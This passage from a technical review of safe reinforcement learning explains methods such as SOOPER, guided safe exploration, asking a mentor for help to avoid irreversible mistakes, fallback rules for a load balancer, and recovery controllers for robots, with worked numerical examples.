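The prior policy also helped the agent find the goal. When the goal was half the size, agents that started their own policy from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes, even with a safe policy as a backup. An agent that started from the prior policy and had a backup that only braked was safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

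### Checking a policy against many possible environments

SOOPER's penalty for uncertainty can overstate the danger. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead samples several models that fit what the agent knows, and requires each policy to meet a slightly stricter safety limit in all of them.

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the agent lowers it to 24, and three models predict that a policy will have costs of 18, 21 and 26. The agent rejects the policy because the highest prediction is above 24, even though the average is below 22. If new data correct the third model's prediction to 23, the agent can use the policy.

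The method also requires the agent to choose a policy that will be informative enough. If the policy with the highest predicted return already meets this requirement, the agent doesn't need to explore further. Learning ends when no safe policy is informative enough.

With high probability, every policy the agent follows has an expected cost within the limit, and learning ends after a finite number of episodes. The final policy's return is then within a chosen tolerance of the best return among reachable policies. A policy is reachable if the agent can get to it from an initial safe policy by small changes, through policies whose expected costs all stay below the limit by a certain margin. The best policy overall may not be reachable, like setting 10 in the earlier example.

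A larger margin can cut off policies that a smaller one would allow. Suppose the limit is 25 and every path to the best policy passes through a policy with a cost of 24. A margin of 0.5 leaves these paths open, but a margin of 2 lowers the effective limit to 23 and closes them, so the guarantee no longer covers the best policy.

The proof assumes that the agent starts with a model whose error has a known bound, and with at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. It also requires enough sampled models for one of them to be close to the truth. For a system with four state variables, an error bound of 3 on the method's scale and a 5% chance that no sampled model is close enough, the formula requires at least 197 million models. The experiments used 30, or 5 when the models were neural networks, so the proof does not cover their safety record.

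Across five simulated tasks, the cautious version performed about as well as a less cautious version that applies the limit only to the average prediction, but only the cautious version consistently stayed within the limit. On a real race car, the cautious version improved on its starting policy while staying within the limit, and the less cautious version incurred higher safety costs. The extra caution therefore prevented harm with little or no loss of return. In the simulated tasks, the cautious version also earned more reward than SOOPER, and both stayed within the limit. MBPO, a similar learner with no added pessimism, exceeded the limit in some of these tasks.

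### A guide that knows only what is dangerous

SOOPER's prior policy contains some information about the task. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a guide before the task is known. The guide learns in a laboratory or simulator where accidents are acceptable. It is rewarded only for moving around as much as possible while keeping its safety cost low.

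The guide then helps a student learn the real task. Leaving out a bonus for varied actions, the student's reward at each step is

task reward + β × log(guide's probability of choosing the student's action)

β is the adjustable weight that also penalises the student for harm, so the guide's influence fades once the student is safe. Suppose the guide would choose an action only 5% of the time. The student loses 6 points for that action when β is 2, but only 0.3 points when β is 0.1.

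The student starts each episode in control, and the guide takes over for the rest of the episode once any harm occurs. Huang and colleagues' student driver often crashed after training under a similar rule, but here the student also learns to imitate the guide, which probably teaches it how to get out of dangerous situations. Because the guide steps in only after some harm has occurred, the method suits a limit on total harm rather than a ban on all harm.

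Yang and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks, with ten runs of each. The method stayed within the safety limit throughout training. SAC-Lagrangian and CPO, which learned without a guide, exceeded the limit early in training and never became safe on the hardest task. These comparisons exclude the guide's own training. The guide is also useful only if the same things are dangerous in the new task.

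The student also needed experience of its own. When the guide collected all the data, training was safe but the student did not learn a good, safe policy. When the student collected all the data, it ended up with a policy similar to the full method's but broke the limit early in training. A guide that had explored less was just as safe, but its students needed more experience to perform well.

### What should trigger the change

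A fixed schedule is the simplest way to relax a restraint, but it doesn't adjust to what the student has learned. Yang and colleagues tested a schedule in which the guide's chance of acting fell by the same amount after every iteration. The guide withdrew too quickly to keep training safe, but it still acted so often early on that the students got too little experience of their own and performed worse. Students also improved more slowly when the weight on imitating the guide was constant or fell on a schedule than when it depended on their safety.

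Performance is a better signal, but the restraint can distort it. A student under a soft reset may look ready to move on because the teacher keeps undoing its mistakes. Performance thresholds also work only if the student can make progress at every stage. A CISR curriculum that began with the hard reset on Frozen Lake could get stuck there, because students who never reach the goal can't get the return they need to move on.

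Reduced uncertainty is the only one of these signals that can show an action is safe before the agent tries it. SafeOpt, SOOPER and the sampling method all use it, but it fails if the assumptions about the environment are wrong, or if caution keeps the agent from collecting the data that would reduce the uncertainty. SOOPER's rule also counts safety costs the agent has already incurred, so the prior policy may take over for the rest of an episode after one unlucky accident, even if the model is perfect.

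How well these methods work also depends on how strongly they push the agent to explore. In SOOPER's tests, too small a bonus for uncertainty kept the safe region from growing, and too large a bonus reduced the reward the agent earned while learning. In tests of the sampling method, setting the exploration requirement too high had the same effect as having none. The agent soon had no safe policy that explored enough, so the algorithm dropped the requirement and the agent stopped exploring.

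## When is learning with no teacher the worse choice?

An unrestrained learner can learn from a mistake only if it can carry on afterwards. In most of the comparisons so far it could, because a simulator put the agent back at the start after every crash. Without such resets, the learner can lose all later rewards through one bad choice.

### A choice the agent can't undo

Suppose an agent stands at a fork between two one-way roads. One road earns 1 point per step forever and the other earns 0, but the agent can't tell which is which. Without a teacher, it has to guess, so its expected total over 1,000 steps is 500 points. If a cautious teacher forbids both roads, the agent must use a fallback, such as waiting at the fork. If the fallback earns c points per step, the total is 1,000c, which is better than guessing only if c is above 0.5. A teacher who answers one question about which road to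 take raises the total to nearly 1,000.

The break-even point depends on the details.

| Version of the example | Expected total without a teacher | Fallback must earn more than |
|---|---|---|
| Two roads, as above | 500 | 0.5 per step |
| Ten roads, only one of them good | 100 | 0.1 per step |
| The bad road also does 400 points of damage | 300 | 0.3 per step |
| The agent returns to the fork every 100 steps | 950 | 0.95 per step |

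In the last row, a wrong guess wastes only 100 steps, and then the agent has learned the way. A fallback is therefore worth imposing only if it is almost as good as the best road.

Asking can help even if the teacher is unreliable. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, the expected total is 700, which is better than guessing or a fallback that yields 0.6 per step, but worse than a fallback that yields 0.8.

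In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They use it to explain why no algorithm can guarantee a high reward in an unknown environment without further assumptions, such as resets, prior knowledge or a mentor.

Plaut and colleagues also point out that some performance measures hide the damage because they compare the agent with the best policy from wherever the agent already is. On the bad road every action earns 0, so an agent stuck there counts as perfect from then on. They instead start the agent and its mentor from the same place and compare their total rewards, which gives the stuck agent a regret of nearly 1,000.

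### Where thorough exploration leads

An agent that meets such forks repeatedly is in greater danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that explore enough to eventually act as well as possible from the position they have reached, in any environment a computer could simulate. They prove that, with probability 1, such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. Incapacitated means that the agent never again has a recognisable chance of causing its own destruction, which implies that a capable agent has lost much of its ability.

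The proof has two steps. First, the agent can never give up on anything. Even after 1,000 failed attempts, there is a possible environment in which the next attempt earns the maximum reward forever, and an agent that stopped trying would miss it. Second, repeated attempts at something dangerous eventually go wrong. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn close to the maximum reward forever.

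The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, and ordinary learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to become optimal in every possible environment. An agent can also avoid the result if it stops exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, but the date may never come. At the start, an agent that weighs expected gains against losses finds the second action worth trying. But if a trial at step 100 gives no reward, the chance that the action will ever give one falls to about 1 in 103, and further trials are no longer worth the reward given up. The agent may therefore miss the better reward through its own caution, even without a teacher.

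Cohen and colleagues' alternative, called Mentee, leaves the exploring to a mentor. At each step it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while, and is more likely to hand over control when the estimate is high. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Since there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over control falls to zero, and Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

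In a test on a 10×10 grid, a mentor whose only skill was avoiding traps was much better than none. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points at every step from then on, and some other cells gave rewards. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Three agents designed to become optimal without help explored until they fell into traps. Mentee scored more than all three and more than its mentor, and it let the mentor act in only 6.7% of steps.

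### Deferring to a mentor when the worst case looks bad

Mentee explores safely, but it can still cause a disaster when it acts on its own beliefs and they are wrong. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, reduce this risk by making the agent pessimistic. Their agent ranks possible models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models.

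Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three models. A new action would earn 0.9 under the first, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third, while a familiar action earns 0.5 under all of them. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models, so the new action's worst case is 0.8 and the agent takes it. With β = 0.95, it also considers the third model and stays with the familiar action.

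With pessimism alone, the agent might never try anything but the familiar action, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor. At each step, the agent draws a guess about the world and the mentor's policy from its current beliefs. The mentor acts instead if its earnings under this guess would beat the agent's worst-case earnings by more than a random margin. The mentor also acts if the agent can't guarantee itself more than 0 in the worst case. If the mentor tries the new action and earns 0.9, the agent gives the third model less weight and can start using the action itself.

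In the long run, this agent does at least about as well as its mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety guarantee that covers dangers the designer never thought of. If something has never happened before, the probability that the agent is the first to cause it, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / w

Here w is the agent's initial belief in a model that matches the real world until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. The agent can't distinguish this model from the real world by experience until the event occurs, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes the model into account and avoids causing the event. With w = 0.001 and β = 0.99999, the risk is at most 1%.

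The guarantees require the agent's models to include the true one, and the calculations are impractical unless the models are very simple. Cohen and Hutter also give no limit on how many times the agent must defer before its performance matches the mentor's.

The agent can outperform its mentor somewhat. If the mentor flips a coin between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 0.5, the agent eventually chooses the better one more than half the time. But as β approaches 1, it becomes almost certain that the agent will never do anything the mentor would never do. So if the mentor always waits at the fork, a very pessimistic agent would wait too, even if one of the roads were far better. Such an agent is safer than one that learns without a teacher, but it can also end up avoiding everything its mentor needlessly avoids.

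### How often the agent has to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, calculate how many questions an agent needs to ask a mentor. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run minus the agent's own chance.

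The first proof shows that a limited number of questions can be almost useless. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal intervals. In each interval, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. The safe action varies between intervals without any pattern. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns about at most 1,000 intervals. It has to guess in the others, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor is always safe. In the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero as runs get longer becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

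The agent can do much better under two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn, such as "brake whenever the reading is above some value". The second, called local generalization, is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. As in SafeOpt, the difference in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the situations, but this agent doesn't need to know L.

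The agent uses the mentor's past answers to predict what the mentor would do now. It then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

Under the 2025 paper's settings, "close enough" means within 0.001 for a run of a million steps in which one number describes each situation. If the mentor braked at 0.5, the agent can brake at 0.5004 without asking, but it must ask before braking at 0.52 unless it has a closer example. When L is 1, a wrong prediction adds at most 0.1% to the risk of catastrophe. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 of these mistakes, for a total added risk of about 3%.

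Plaut and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that such an agent also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor, even if some errors are irreversible. The agent loses at most 1 point per step by ending up in a worse situation than its mentor, so a 3% chance of this reduces its average reward by at most about 3%. Unlike the algorithms that never break a cost limit, this agent doesn't need to start from a known safe policy.

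The number of questions grows in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe a situation. The bound on regret grows at the same rate, apart from logarithms. The table ignores constants.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question in a million-step run | Length of run for this share to fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 steps |
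| 3 | 18% | 100 million steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² steps |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² steps |

An agent with a camera would have to ask for help at almost every step, because its images contain thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues suggest that examples collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions. Their agent must also measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which no current method can do. The theory proves that asking for help can solve the problem of irreversible mistakes, but the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

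### Training wheels for a load balancer

Engineers sometimes have an easier safeguard than a mentor, a simple rule that works tolerably well in any situation. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) used such a rule as "training wheels" for a load balancer, a program that decides which server should handle each incoming request, such as a web search. The program also decides how long to wait before sending a duplicate to a second server in case the first is slow. Duplicates speed up responses when the servers are quiet but can overwhelm them when busy.

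The agent learned while running a simulated system of ten servers. If any server's queue reached 100 requests, the fallback rule took over and sent each new request to the shortest queue, without duplicating it, until all the queues were empty. The rule used only queue lengths, so it didn't need the estimates of expected loss that a value-based teacher relies on.

An agent without training wheels started by making random choices and sent far too many duplicates. Its queues grew without limit within the first 1% of the experiment, and it could not recover from its earlier mistakes. Mao and colleagues note that such a backlog can prevent further learning. The agent with training wheels also regularly exceeded the queue limit at this stage, but the fallback rule kept clearing the queues. Response times rarely exceeded the target of 100 milliseconds, and the agent could learn from both good and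 bad choices. The comparison between the two agents covers only this first 1%.

Even with the fallback rule in place, the agent learned to outperform it. The workload changed suddenly three times, and the agent adapted each time. On the two workloads for which Mao and colleagues report the final comparison, it reduced response times by 9.8% and 11.5% compared with the best fixed rule.

This is partly because the agent lost reward whenever the fallback rule was active. Without this penalty, it would have learned to break the queue limit quickly, because the fallback rule performed better than its own early choices. Mao and colleagues prove that banning unsafe states with an unlimited penalty doesn't change the best policy if that policy never enters those states. A good load balancer rarely needs a queue of 100 requests, but a threshold of five might have ruled out better policies.

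### Robots that fall

A fall can break a robot or leave it unable to continue until someone stands it up. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated robots with a recovery controller. The controller took over when a robot's height or tilt was too far from normal, steadied the robot and handed control back. The region in which the robot could act for itself grew during training.

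The robots fell less often than with plain PPO, by a factor of 255 on HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), 43 on the four-legged Ant, and 21 on a model of the Unitree Go1 robot dog. Their final rewards matched or exceeded PPO's.

Ant was the hardest test because its recovery controller was weak, and 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall. SafeExplorer still reached the success threshold of 2,250 points in all ten runs, while plain PPO never reached it. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which treated falls as a cost, also failed in every run. Two earlier methods that used the same recovery controller failed every time too, so having a teacher was not enough by itself.

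The methods differ in how the student learns from a rescue. The two earlier methods treat the recovery controller's actions as if the student had chosen them, so the student may get credit for a rescue it did not perform. SafeExplorer adjusts the student's choices only for steps the student controlled. It also trains the student to imitate the recovery controller, but only when a rescue succeeded. This imitation added 2,524 points on Ant.

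The reward comparison somewhat favours SafeExplorer. The final rewards come from the last tenth of training, when the recovery controller could still step in, so they do not measure how well the robots would run without it. The fall counts also depend on already having a recovery controller, and the experiments did not include physical robots.

*Robot Trains Robot* (2025) used a robot arm as the teacher for a physical humanoid learning to walk on a treadmill. The arm held the humanoid upright and, when it detected a failure, lifted it so that training could restart. The arm gradually reduced its support, and by the end of training it carried almost none of the humanoid's weight. Like the returns to the fork in the earlier example, these resets mean that a mistake that would have ended learning only interrupts it briefly.

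A robot can also learn when to ask for such a reset. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and can't get it back. Their algorithm learns to recognise and avoid such situations, and asks for help if it gets into one. In simulated tasks, it needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing methods.

Help is less valuable when a failed attempt only wastes time. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight people supervised a simulated robot and took over when they thought it was doing badly. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Working with physical robots, Zhao and colleagues found that letting the robot explore by itself within safety boundaries was often more effective than frequent guidance in uncertain situations. They recommend that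 the operator complete the task in the first three to five episodes. After that, they recommend letting the robot continue until time runs out, even if it goes badly off course, and demonstrating the whole task again only after five failures in a row.
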